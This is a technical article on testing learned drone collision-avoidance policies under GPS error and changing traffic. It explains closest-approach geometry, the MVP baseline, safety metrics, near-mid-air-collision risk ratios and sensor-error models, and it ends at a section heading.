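# Testing learned collision-avoidance policies under sensor noise and changing inbound traffic

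## How a learned separation policy works and what can change around it

Drones, air taxis and other vehicles that share a space without a human controller need an automatic way to stay apart. One option is to train one with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards and penalties for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function that turns what a vehicle currently observes into an action such as a change of speed or heading. This function is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained separation policies for airliners, small delivery drones and electric air taxis, mostly in simulation.

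For example, delivery drones might approach a landing site on a warehouse roof from several directions. Only one can land at a time, so the others have to slow down, circle or take longer paths without coming too close to each other. Each drone runs a copy of the same policy, which was trained in a simulator. In real use, the drones will know each other's positions less exactly than they did in the simulator, and the traffic will differ somewhat from the training traffic. Testing can show whether the policy still keeps the drones apart under those conditions, but understanding the tests requires knowing how the policy works.

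### The control loop

The ownship is the drone whose decision is under consideration, and an intruder is any other drone it may come too close to. Each drone is the ownship in its own calculations and an intruder in its neighbours'.

Most drones get their position from satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS, and learn about their neighbours by radio. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) standards, each aircraft broadcasts its identity, location, altitude and speed to nearby aircraft and the nearest ground station, according to *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026). Air traffic control can check an airliner's position with radar, but a small drone's broadcast position comes straight from its own GPS receiver. A GPS fault over one district can therefore corrupt the ownship's position and every intruder's position at the same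 time. This weakness is the focus of *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* by Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026).

Software on the drone assembles these reports into an observation, which is an array of numbers. In Zongo and colleagues' design, the array has one row for the ownship and one for each nearby intruder, and each row holds two position coordinates, heading, speed, distance to the destination and the previous action. From this array, the policy returns a probability for each of three commands: slow down by 2.57 m/s (5 knots), hold speed, or speed up by the same amount. The flight controller carries out the chosen command, all the vehicles move for one second, new reports arrive, and the loop repeats. Other designs use different time steps and controls. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*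 (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020), each airliner chooses a speed change every 12 seconds. In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz, 2024), the policy controls only the heading of arriving aircraft.

Training adds a reward to the loop. In the scheme of Brittain and colleagues, an aircraft receives −1 at any decision step when its nearest neighbour is closer than 3 nautical miles, and −0.001 for any change of speed. The small penalty discourages needless speed changes, and the thousand-to-one ratio keeps it from competing with safety. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total

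E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty a hundred decisions away still counts for more than a third of an immediate one, so the policy can learn to slow down well before a squeeze develops. Each update of the network raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average and lowers the probability of the rest. After many episodes, an episode being one simulated scenario from start to finish, the designers stop the updates and put the same network on every vehicle.

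The simulator has access to the true positions, which a drone in flight does not. Zongo and colleagues compute the reward from the true positions but give the policy the possibly corrupted observation, reasoning that a collision is a physical event whatever the sensors report. This distinction also matters in testing, because a test that scores safety on reported positions can miss the failures that incorrect reports cause.

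### What counts as too close

Designers draw a protected zone around each vehicle, which no other vehicle may enter. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) gives the zone's standard size as about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft and its typical size as 50 to 200 m for drones. A 20 m position error is therefore trivial for an airliner but can be a large share of a drone's margin.

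*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) defines three events of increasing severity. A conflict occurs when one vehicle is predicted to enter another's protected zone within a set look-ahead time if both keep their present course and speed. A loss of separation occurs when a vehicle actually enters that zone. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when the two come within a much smaller distance of each other. Usage varies between papers. Brittain and colleagues use "conflict" for two aircraft already closer than 3 nautical miles, which is a loss of separation under these definitions.

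A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is usually defined as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, traces this definition to a 1983 safety study of the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. Engineers count NMACs because real collisions are too rare for good statistics, and because many simulators represent an aircraft as a point with no physical size. The traditional assumption for crewed aircraft is at least ten NMACs for every collision. For small drones, many with wingspans of 15 feet or less, Weinert and colleagues argue that the volume is too large and overstates the risk. Two drones at the same height with 50 m protected zones could come within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, and so have an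 NMAC, without ever losing separation. An NMAC count is nearly meaningless without the distances used to define it, yet Weinert and colleagues list a string of publications that use the term and never define it.

### Predicting the closest approach

Detecting a conflict means finding the closest point of approach (CPA), the moment and distance at which two vehicles will be nearest to each other. Let r be the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and v the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. If neither vehicle turns or changes speed, their relative position after t seconds is r + vt. The squared length of that vector is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², and setting its derivative to zero gives

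t = −(r·v) / |v|²

distance = |r + vt|

A negative t means that the closest approach has already happened. If v is zero, the gap never changes and there is no single closest moment. (Rahman and colleagues subtract the velocities the other way round, so their version of the first formula has no minus sign.)

For example, an intruder near the landing site might be 300 m ahead of the ownship and 40 m to its left, with the distance ahead shrinking by 20 m every second. Then r = (300, 40) m and v = (−20, 0) m/s, which gives r·v = −6000 and |v|² = 400, so the closest approach is 15 seconds away. The drones will then be 40 m apart, since r + vt = (0, 40) m. If the protected zone has a radius of 50 m, this is a conflict, although the drones are still just over 300 m apart. The intruder would enter the zone 30 m before the closest point, after 13.5 seconds, so a detector with a look-ahead of 10 seconds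 would not flag the pair yet.

All this holds only for straight flight at constant speed. Rahman and colleagues note that the method can miss conflicts caused by a planned turn, and drones waiting to land turn often.

### The untrained alternative

The usual comparison for a learned policy is a geometric method with no training in it, the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP). Martin Eby devised the original idea and Jacco Hoekstra and colleagues refined it. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, a study of electric air taxis, give its simplest form:

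change of velocity = (protected radius − predicted CPA distance) / time to CPA

The velocity change points in the direction that moves the predicted closest approach out of the protected zone. In the example, the drones would pass 10 m too close and have 15 seconds to gain that distance, so the ownship adds 10/15 ≈ 0.67 m/s to its right, away from the side on which the intruder will pass. With this change, the CPA formulas give a closest approach of 49.97 m, just inside the zone, because the sideways motion also tilts the relative path slightly. The fuller formula in Rahman and colleagues includes a geometric correction for this effect, which brings the closest approach to 50 m.

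If the intruder also runs MVP, it shifts the opposite way, and the two pass about 60 m apart without exchanging plans. When there are several conflicts at once, MVP adds up the velocity changes for each, and it recalculates them at each time step.

Adding vectors can also cause problems. If two intruders are due to pass on opposite sides of the ownship at the same time and distance, the changes they produce cancel and the ownship stays on its original course. More generally, a manoeuvre that solves one conflict may create another with a third drone, whose own manoeuvre disturbs a fourth. *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* describes geometric methods as very efficient at moderate densities but hampered at higher ones by the unpredictable joint behaviour of neighbouring aircraft. Package delivery in cities could bring densities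 orders of magnitude higher than any in crewed aviation. According to *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), there are also too many possible conflict geometries for experts to write a rule for each. Reinforcement learning looked attractive because the policy trains in dense traffic that includes these knock-on effects.

According to the 2022 work, learned methods could not yet match geometric ones, and an earlier learned policy from the same group prevented fewer losses of separation than MVP at high density, where learning was supposed to help. The 2022 method is therefore a hybrid in which a trained policy sets MVP's look-ahead time and chooses whether to vary heading, speed or altitude, and MVP computes the manoeuvre. Learned policies have improved since, but these results are a good reason to run MVP on the same scenarios as any learned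 policy. MVP has no training traffic to overfit to, but it uses the same position reports, so bad sensing can degrade its performance too.

### Three different changes

Back at the warehouse roof, suppose that losses of separation go up one afternoon. At least three quite different things could have happened.

The sensors may become less accurate while the traffic itself stays the same, at least until a drone acts on a wrong report. Signals bouncing off tall buildings shift GPS positions by 10 to 60 m in dense city streets, according to measurements that Zongo and colleagues cite. In the worked example, an error of 1 m/s in the intruder's reported sideways velocity can move the predicted closest approach from 40 m to about 55 m. The calculation then no longer predicts a conflict, although the intruder is still on course to pass at 40 m.

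Traffic may also differ from what the policy saw in training, even if every position report is perfect. A lunchtime rush could bring a drone every 20 seconds instead of one a minute, or a new depot to the west could send arrivals across the existing stream.

Finally, the other vehicles may behave differently. For example, the same number of drones may arrive from the same directions at the same times, but some belong to another operator whose software brakes where the trained policy would turn. An intruder that used to give way may now hold its course.

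*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates such changes by breaking one step of interaction into five components: the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the way the system carries out the policy, the transition dynamics (how one state leads to the next) and the reward. Worse sensing alters the observation mechanism, p(o | s), the probability of observation o when the true state is s. A different set of drones at the start of an episode alters the starting states. Other vehicles' behaviour fits under the transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), because those vehicles help determine which state s′ follows when the ownship takes action a in state s. Later arrivals fit there too, so traffic and behaviour are harder to separate from each other than from sensing. *Robust Gymnasium*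 (2025), a benchmark for testing reinforcement learning under disturbance, likewise has separate modules for corrupting observations and changing the environment.

The changes are easy to confuse because each one can affect other parts of the system. If every drone runs the same policy on the same kind of GPS data, noise changes how the neighbours manoeuvre too. Denser traffic puts them in situations where the same software produces different actions. In a simulation, the experimenter knows which component they changed. Inferring the cause of a rise in losses of separation is much harder, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

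With MVP, one can calculate the effect of an error by hand. For example, a 5 m error in the miss distance predicted 15 seconds ahead changes the commanded velocity by a third of a metre per second. A trained policy has no short formula that allows this. Its designers wrote the reward, the list of inputs and the training scenarios, but optimisation produced the behaviour, which sometimes includes conventions that nobody specified. Waltz and colleagues found that their aircraft learned to circle the landing site, and that the direction depended on the random seed of the training run.

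Conventions like that can work well as long as conditions resemble training. If all the neighbours circle clockwise, a policy may come to depend on it, and a single visitor going the other way then creates a situation the policy never met in training. In heavier traffic, slowing down to open a gap may crowd the drones behind. Aziz and Wei warn that a policy tuned for moderate traffic may become unsafe when traffic is dense and overcautious when it is light. If a policy picks from a few discrete commands, a small sensor error near the boundary between "hold" and "slow down" can flip the command, and a jittery position reading may flip it back a second later. Noise might also make the policy brake too often, which could keep the drones apart but create long queues. These reactions are hard to predict, because one policy may show them and another, trained by the same recipe from a different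 seed, may not.

Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a policy will pass the others. In published benchmarks and their own experiments in simple grid worlds, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, and that no method was best for every component. None of the studies they selected for their survey tested a change in the observation mechanism.

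## Stating the safety claim and choosing what to measure

"The policy is robust" is too vague to test. A policy might cope with position errors of 10 m and fail at 30 m, or cope with both as long as traffic is light. For the drones at the warehouse roof, a version that a test could refute might be:

*With GPS errors of up to 30 m, and one to three arrivals a minute from the directions in the training scenarios, this trained policy causes at most 0.1 losses of separation per flight hour, and no more than MVP causes on the same scenarios.*

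"This trained policy" means one network with fixed weights. A claim about the training recipe needs training runs from several seeds. The claim should also say whether the limit applies to every combination of noise and traffic or only to the average. If the rate is 0.02 in nine combinations and 0.7 in the tenth, the average is 0.088, which passes a limit of 0.1 even though the rate in the tenth combination is seven times that limit.

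Running MVP on the same scenarios shows whether the learned policy does any better, and running the learned policy with perfect sensing shows how much harm the noise does. Percentage increases can mislead. If noise takes one policy from 10 losses to 11 and another from 1 to 2, the first gets 10% worse and the second 100% worse, but the second is still much safer.

The safety threshold should be set before the experiment and come from an outside source. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2023) uses a US Department of Transportation target for general aviation of 0.94 mid-air collisions per 100,000 flight hours. The study simulated air taxis on three routes that share two bottlenecks. A scheduler delayed departures to limit how many aircraft reached a bottleneck in any 200 seconds, and a learned policy adjusted speeds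 in flight. The limit was raised from 1 to 11 aircraft, with 30 simulation runs at each level. The learned policy met the target at limits up to 7 and missed it at 8, with an estimated 3.70 collisions. A simple rule that slows an aircraft when the one ahead is near met the target only up to 4. These results give a testable safety claim about traffic, but the claim does not cover sensor noise because each simulated aircraft had full information about the others.

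### What the common measures leave out

Suppose two policies each handle 1,000 flights to the roof, in 100 episodes of ten drones. The protected zone has a radius of 50 m, and an NMAC here means that two drones are less than 15 m apart. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average flight time | 6 min | 9 min |
| Speed and heading changes | 600 | 3,000 |
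| Losses of separation | 12 | 9 |
| Losses per episode | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Losses per flight hour | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Losses per 1,000 manoeuvres | 20 | 3 |
| Total time in violation | 24 s | 90 s |
| Smallest distance | 44 m | 12 m |
| NMACs | 0 | 1 |

Policy B has fewer losses of separation than policy A, but they last longer, with an average of 10 seconds compared with 2 seconds for policy A. In one of policy B's losses, two drones came within 12 m of each other. Policy B has 25% fewer losses per episode and 50% fewer per flight hour. The reduction per flight hour is larger only because its drones spend longer in the air. Its rate of losses per manoeuvre is almost seven times lower, mostly because it manoeuvres five times as often.

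Losses per flight hour are still useful for comparison with official targets, which often use the same unit. Measuring losses per completed flight would remove the reward for flying slowly. Losses per episode can be compared only if the episodes are alike. Ten drones make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so losses per episode will usually rise with density even if each pair is as safe as before.

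Time in violation has a different weakness, since one loss of 60 seconds and thirty losses of 2 seconds give the same total. Severity measures add the depth of the violation. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) uses the number of metres by which a pair falls short of a 300 m minimum, so two aircraft 290 m apart score 10 m. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a study of remotely piloted aircraft, combines depth and duration in a "Penetration Integral":

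PI = Σ min( (4000 − h)/4000, (450 − z)/450 ) × (35 − τ)/35 × Δt

Here h and z are the horizontal and vertical miss distances in feet, τ is a modified time to closest approach in seconds, and Δt is the length of a time step. The sum covers the time the aircraft are in violation. For example, with h = 2,000, z = 90 and τ = 14, the depth term is 0.5 and the time term is 0.6, so each second adds 0.3. Five seconds at that rate would score 1.5, and forty seconds would score 12. In the study, scores below 2 count as benign and scores above 10 as significant.

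Minimum distance has the advantage of needing no threshold, but averaging it across episodes can hide a dangerous one. Zongo and colleagues report the smallest separation in each episode, averaged over 100 episodes, alongside the number of NMACs. If the smallest separation were 80 m in 99 episodes and 5 m in the other, the average would still be about 79 m. The lowest few values are therefore more informative about safety than the mean.

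### NMACs and the risk ratio

NMAC distances differ between studies. The 2021 study uses 500 feet horizontally and 120 feet vertically, rather than the usual 100 feet vertically. Chen and colleagues, whose aircraft all fly at one altitude, use 150 m horizontally. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses 100 m for small drones. Its separation standard is also 100 m, so an NMAC and a loss of separation are the same event in that study.

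The risk ratio divides the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system by the probability without it, on the same encounters. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, simulated pilots receiving advice from versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA supports. When the pilot ignored all the advice, the probability of an NMAC was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per encounter. When the pilot followed the vertical and speed advice, it was 1.50 × 10⁻⁵. The risk ratio is therefore

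(1.50 × 10⁻⁵) / (3.01 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.005

A risk ratio of 0.005 means that the system reduces near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by about 99.5%. Katz and colleagues give the International Civil Aviation Organization's limits as 0.18 against intruders with no avoidance system and 0.04 against intruders that have one, so 0.005 is well below both.

It also assumes that the pilot follows all the advice. In the same simulations, Katz and colleagues modelled a pilot who receives vertical, horizontal and speed advice, ignores all of it 10% of the time, and often follows only part of it. With this pilot, the probability of an NMAC was 4.77 × 10⁻⁴, a risk ratio of 0.16.

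The difference matters for the air-taxi result, because Chen and colleagues did not observe collisions. They counted NMACs and estimated the collisions as

collisions = P(collision given NMAC) × 0.005 × NMACs

The 0.005 is Katz and colleagues' risk ratio for an ACAS X unit that would act after the learned policy had failed. The first factor, 0.00504, comes from simulated traffic with no avoidance. With these two factors, the target of 0.94 collisions per 100,000 hours allows 0.37 NMACs per flight hour, or about one every 2.7 hours. At 7 aircraft per window, the learned policy had an estimated 0.66 collisions per 100,000 hours. With a risk ratio of 0.16 instead of 0.005, the estimate would be about 21, far above the target. Automated aircraft may well obey every advisory, but most of the apparent safety here comes from an ACAS X unit that was not simulated with the policy.

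The probability that an NMAC results in a collision also depends on the size of the aircraft. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, cite a probability of 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and 0.0006 to 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. The same risk ratio can therefore correspond to very different collision risks.

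Underhill and colleagues split the NMACs that remain with the avoidance system in use into two groups. Unresolved NMACs would have happened without the system, and it failed to prevent them. Induced NMACs happen only because of the avoidance manoeuvres. Suppose a million encounters produce 3,010 NMACs without avoidance and 15 with it, of which 12 are unresolved and 3 are induced. The unresolved risk ratio is 12/3,010 ≈ 0.004 and the induced risk ratio is 3/3,010 ≈ 0.001, for a total of about 0.005. If 3 were unresolved and 12 induced, the total would be the same, but the system would be causing most of the remaining NMACs. Underhill and colleagues expect a few induced NMACs in any changing encounter and treat a large number as a warning about the avoidance logic.

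Position errors make it more important to separate induced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from unresolved ones, because these errors can make a safe pass look like a conflict and prompt a manoeuvre towards another drone. To tell the two apart, the tester runs each encounter twice from the same starting conditions, with and without avoidance. The test set must also include pairs that would have passed safely. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) compares aircraft-detection networks on 1,000 encounters that all end in an NMAC if no aircraft manoeuvres. Such a set is good for finding missed threats but cannot reveal an induced NMAC.

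In continuous traffic, the pairs no longer match up after the first few manoeuvres, so only the totals can be compared. Without the scheduler, Chen and colleagues' rule-based method had a risk ratio of 4.4 in heavy traffic, much worse than no avoidance. Aircraft slowed to their minimum speed, blocked the route and had few options left. The learned policy had a risk ratio of 0.95 in the same traffic, barely better than no avoidance, and 0.13 in medium traffic.

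### Three meanings of "safety margin"

"Margin" can refer to three different quantities that are all measured in metres but are not interchangeable. It can mean the distance left over in an encounter, so two drones with a 50 m protected zone that pass 62 m apart have a margin of 12 m. It can also mean an extra distance chosen for training. If the designers trained the policy with an 80 m zone, they might call the additional 30 m a margin. A third meaning is the size of disturbance the policy tolerates before it crosses a threshold. If losses of separation stay below the limit until position errors reach 25 m, a tester might call 25 m the margin.

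In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars' radius or their small random movements, although their average positions were the same in every episode. The basic reward included a penalty for each step inside a pillar and a small penalty for every step taken. One version added a clearance term, a penalty that started 80 mm from the pillar's surface and grew as the arm's tip came closer. Hao trained each version 30 times on pillars with a radius of 30 mm and tested it on radii up to 55 mm.

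| Pillar radius | Safe success without clearance term | Safe success with clearance term |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

Safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar. At the training radius, the versions with and without the clearance term were statistically indistinguishable in safe success, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference in their clearances. The arm passed 9.6 mm from the pillar on average without the term and 47.9 mm with it. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a pass at 1 mm is penalized no more than a pass at 50 mm, and the per-step penalty favors the shorter path.

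The 80 mm training zone produced only 47.9 mm of clearance because the step cost discouraged wider clearance. How much growth in radius the policy tolerated depends on the required rate of safe success. At 88%, it tolerated at least 25 mm, the largest growth tested. At 90%, the limit was between 20 and 25 mm.

Raising the collision penalty was not a reliable substitute for the clearance term. Hao raised the penalty 25-fold in ten training runs and 50-fold in another ten. Only one run in the first group and two in the second stayed above 50% at the largest radius. Without the clearance term, letting the policy observe the pillars did not significantly lower the collision rate either.

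The collapse was this large partly because the simulated arm could pass straight through a pillar for a small penalty, so it had little reason to go round as the pillars grew. Hao also tested only one task with a fixed layout. But any separation reward that is zero outside the protected zone and favours short or direct paths creates the same incentive to skim the edge, and a recent drone study uses a reward of this kind.

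### A landing-flow test in detail

In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to the warehouse roof example. The team, from TU Delft and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), trained a single ground-based controller to merge ten arriving drones into a line towards a landing pad. At the start of each episode, the simulator placed each drone at a random bearing within 45° of the approach direction and a random distance of 5 to 20 nautical miles from the merging point. At every decision, the controller could change each drone's heading by up to 25° and its speed by up to half a knot. The controller received a reward of −1 for each time step with a loss of separation, plus a small penalty when drones pointed away from the merging point.

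The team trained controllers with two standard learning algorithms for 4 million time steps. Proximal policy optimisation failed because its drones flew a holding pattern instead of going in to land. Soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, produced a working policy. The team compared this policy with MVP running separately on each drone.

Training used a protected zone with a radius of 0.15 nautical miles (278 m), and the main test used 0.075 (139 m). This is a sensible precaution when the reward is flat outside the zone, because a policy that learns to skim the larger zone still clears the smaller one by 139 m. Over 10,000 test episodes, MVP and the learned policy both had a mean of zero losses of separation. The learned policy's episodes were 25% shorter, and it had "0.015% more outliers". Vlaskin and colleagues conclude that MVP is marginally safer and the learned policy is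 faster.

The safety half of that conclusion rests on a figure, 0.015%, whose unit is unclear. The study describes it as "outliers" in the results section and as "more intrusions" in the discussion. As a share of the 10,000 episodes, it would be 1.5 episodes, which is not a possible count. If it is a percentage increase in intrusions, interpreting it requires MVP's total, which the study does not give. It could be a share of time steps, since the study's main safety measure is the number of time steps in violation. The mean of zero must also be rounded, because a single outlier would raise it above zero. If the difference amounts to one or two episodes, it is too small to rank the methods. Reporting how many of the 10,000 episodes contained a loss under each method would have made the difference clear.

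The learned policy also issued commands less often than MVP, every 50 seconds rather than every 10. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 500 m in 50 seconds, more than three times the radius of the test zone. Vlaskin and colleagues chose the longer interval to represent communication delay in a central system and to keep training short, and they suggest that it may explain some of the outliers. They also suggest that the reward trades some safety for efficiency. Running MVP at 50-second intervals as well would help separate the two explanations.

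The benefit of the larger training zone is uncertain for a similar reason. The gap between the methods narrowed when the test zone shrank from 0.15 to 0.075 nautical miles, but a smaller zone is easier to keep clear regardless of training. The comparison needs a policy trained on the 0.075 zone. MVP should also have the option of using the 0.15 zone, since it steers aircraft to the edge of whatever zone it is given.

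The controller's network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it can handle only ten drones, and the study could not vary the number. It also had exact knowledge of every drone's state. The study therefore supports no claim about sensor noise or about more or fewer arrivals, and Vlaskin and colleagues recommend both for future work. (Some of the same researchers did add position noise for a decentralised policy, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, from 2025.)

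They claim that random starting positions guarantee "generalization over the sample space that the environment offers". Random starts make it harder for a policy to memorise one scenario, but they guarantee very little. Training rewards good average performance, so a policy can have an excellent average and still fail in an arrangement of drones it seldom or never encountered. The outliers are failures inside that sample space. Random starts offer no assurance outside it, such as when a drone arrives from behind the merging point or an eleventh drone joins the queue.

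### Delay and needless manoeuvres

The failed controller in the landing study shows why safety figures should be reported with efficiency figures. Drones that circle forever may stay apart, but they never deliver anything. Chen and colleagues report a milder example. In heavy traffic, three of their arrangements met the collision target, but average ground delays were 43 minutes with the scheduler alone, 8 minutes with the scheduler and the rule-based method, and under 3 minutes with the scheduler and the learned policy. The scheduler alone was the safest, with no estimated collisions, because it let only one aircraft through each bottleneck every 200 seconds.

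Needless alerts and manoeuvres can also cause problems. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, warns that unnecessary alerts can cause fatigue and distrust among pilots of crewed aircraft. It therefore recommends measuring how often a system alerts in encounters that are not dangerous. According to *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, frequent or abrupt speed changes can destabilise drones, especially those carrying a payload, and raise the risk for nearby traffic.

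More advice can reduce safety. When Katz and colleagues added speed advice to vertical and horizontal advice, the NMAC probability fell from 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for a pilot who followed all the advice. It rose by 44% for a pilot who followed only some of it, because that pilot sometimes followed the speed advice alone, which is much less effective.

Counting unnecessary manoeuvres requires the same paired runs as separating unresolved from induced NMACs. A manoeuvre is unnecessary if the two drones would have stayed apart without avoidance. In a noise test, this count can rise long before losses of separation do. If the extra braking lengthens the queue, the traffic has changed and the original safety claim may no longer cover it.

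## Modelling the sensor error

The example claim for the warehouse roof allowed "GPS errors of up to 30 m", which two testers could read differently. One might shift every reported position by a new random amount each second, while the other might shift one drone's reported position 30 m west for the whole episode. A policy could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so the result means little until the tester has specified the error.

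### Kinds of error

In this table, s is the true value, o is the reported value and t is the time step.

| Error | Model |
|---|---|
| Independent random error | oₜ = sₜ + eₜ, with a new eₜ from N(0, σ²) at every step |
| Constant bias | oₜ = sₜ + b, with one b for the whole episode |
| Drift correlated in time | oₜ = sₜ + eₜ, with eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + σ√(1 − ρ²)wₜ and wₜ from N(0, 1) |
| Error shared by several vehicles | o = s + c + u, with the same c for every vehicle and a separate u for each |
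| Missing message | A new report arrives with probability p; otherwise the last one stays in use |
| Delay | oₜ = sₜ₋d, where d is the delay |
| Missed or false detection | A real intruder is absent with probability m; a ghost intruder appears with probability f |
| Bounded worst-case error | oₜ is the most harmful value that satisfies \|oₜ − sₜ\| ≤ κ |

N(0, σ²) is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the drift model, ρ is the correlation between one step and the next, and the factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the overall standard deviation at σ. The value of ρ depends on the length of the step. A correlation of 0.95 after one second is equivalent to 0.995 after a tenth of a second, so a tester who shortens the steps from one second to a tenth but keeps ρ at 0.95 makes the drift about ten times faster. Stating a time constant (here about 20 seconds) avoids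 this error because it doesn't depend on the step length.

The worst-case model represents an attacker or a pessimist. In the version that Zongo and colleagues use, each observation is correct with probability 1 − R, and with probability R the simulator replaces it with

corrupted state = true state − κ × sign(∇V)

Here V is a trained network's estimate of future reward, and ∇V gives the direction to move each input to raise that estimate. The formula moves every input by its full bound in the direction that lowers the estimate. The bounds are 60 m for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5° for heading. If both coordinates move by 60 m, the drone appears 85 m from its true position.

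This model draws a new corruption every second, independently of the last. As Zongo and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker who transmits counterfeit GPS signals would shift the reported position slowly enough for the motion to look plausible. At 1 m/s, the error would reach 60 m after a minute without any suspicious jump.

### Errors in velocity and over time

Suppose that a drone broadcasts only its position, with an independent error of 12 m (one standard deviation) on each axis. A neighbour estimates the drone's velocity by subtracting two positions broadcast one second apart. The two errors combine to √2 × 12 ≈ 17 m, so the velocity estimate is off by about 17 m/s on each axis, nearly as much as the 20 m/s cruising speed of Zongo and colleagues' simulated drones. Over a 15-second prediction, this produces a position error of about 250 m on each axis, five times the radius of a 50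 m protected zone.

Measuring velocity separately avoids this. GNSS receivers can measure velocity from the Doppler shift of the satellite signals, and many broadcasts include it. A 0.5 m/s error in the measured velocity adds only 7.5 m of error to the predicted position after 15 seconds.

A simulator that computes velocity from noisy positions may therefore model a much worse sensor than the drones carry. Adding noise to position but leaving velocity exact makes the test too easy. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*, by Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, compared MVP with two other geometric methods under position error alone and left errors in speed and heading for later work.

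Correlation in time makes differences between readings more accurate but averages less so. With a correlation of 0.95 from one second to the next, two successive 12 m errors are nearly equal and mostly cancel, so the velocity error falls from 17 to 3.8 m/s. For an average of n readings, the variance is

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρᵏ]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket equals 1. Averaging 100 readings then cuts the error to 0.1 of its size, from 12 m to 1.2 m. With ρ = 0.95, the bracket is about 31.4 and the error falls only to √(31.4/100) ≈ 0.56 of its size, or 6.7 m. The hundred readings are worth about three independent ones. A constant bias does not shrink at all.

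Independent noise can make a policy look robust because the errors cancel over a few seconds, or fragile if the policy reacts to every jump. Testing with such noise does not show how the policy copes when a drone appears 30 m to one side of its true position for half a minute.

### Errors that two drones share

Separation depends on the position of one drone relative to another. If both reports contain the same error c, subtracting them removes it:

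(s₂ + c + u₂) − (s₁ + c + u₁) = s₂ − s₁ + u₂ − u₁

If each drone's position has an error of 12 m per axis and the errors are independent, the relative position of two drones is off by about 17 m per axis. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 12 × √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 7.6 m. Shifting every drone's reported position 60 m east leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but the drones may still miss the landing pad because the error does not cancel relative to the ground.

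Some GNSS errors are almost identical for neighbouring drones, including errors in the satellites' clocks and predicted orbits and delays in the atmosphere. For two receivers within tens of kilometres of each other, subtracting one's measurements from the other's reduces these errors to tens of centimetres, according to *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons* (Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues, 2025). Errors from reflected signals remain, because they depend on the buildings around each receiver.

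Flight tests in Berlin, reported in *LTE-Based Scalable Drone Communication* by Frickenstein, Lochow and colleagues, show how well cancellation can work. Two drones shared their raw satellite measurements, and software computed their relative position from the satellites that both could receive. The average error was about 0.5 m on each axis. Ordinary broadcasts contain computed positions instead of raw measurements. Two receivers may have used different satellites to compute them, so subtracting one position from the other may cancel much less of the error.

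Drones can also have different errors at the same moment. In Zongo and colleagues' model, the corruption can affect every row of the observation at once, but each row has its own position error. For example, the corruption could move the ownship 60 m east and the intruder 60 m west, which changes the apparent gap by 120 m.

### What "30 m accuracy" means

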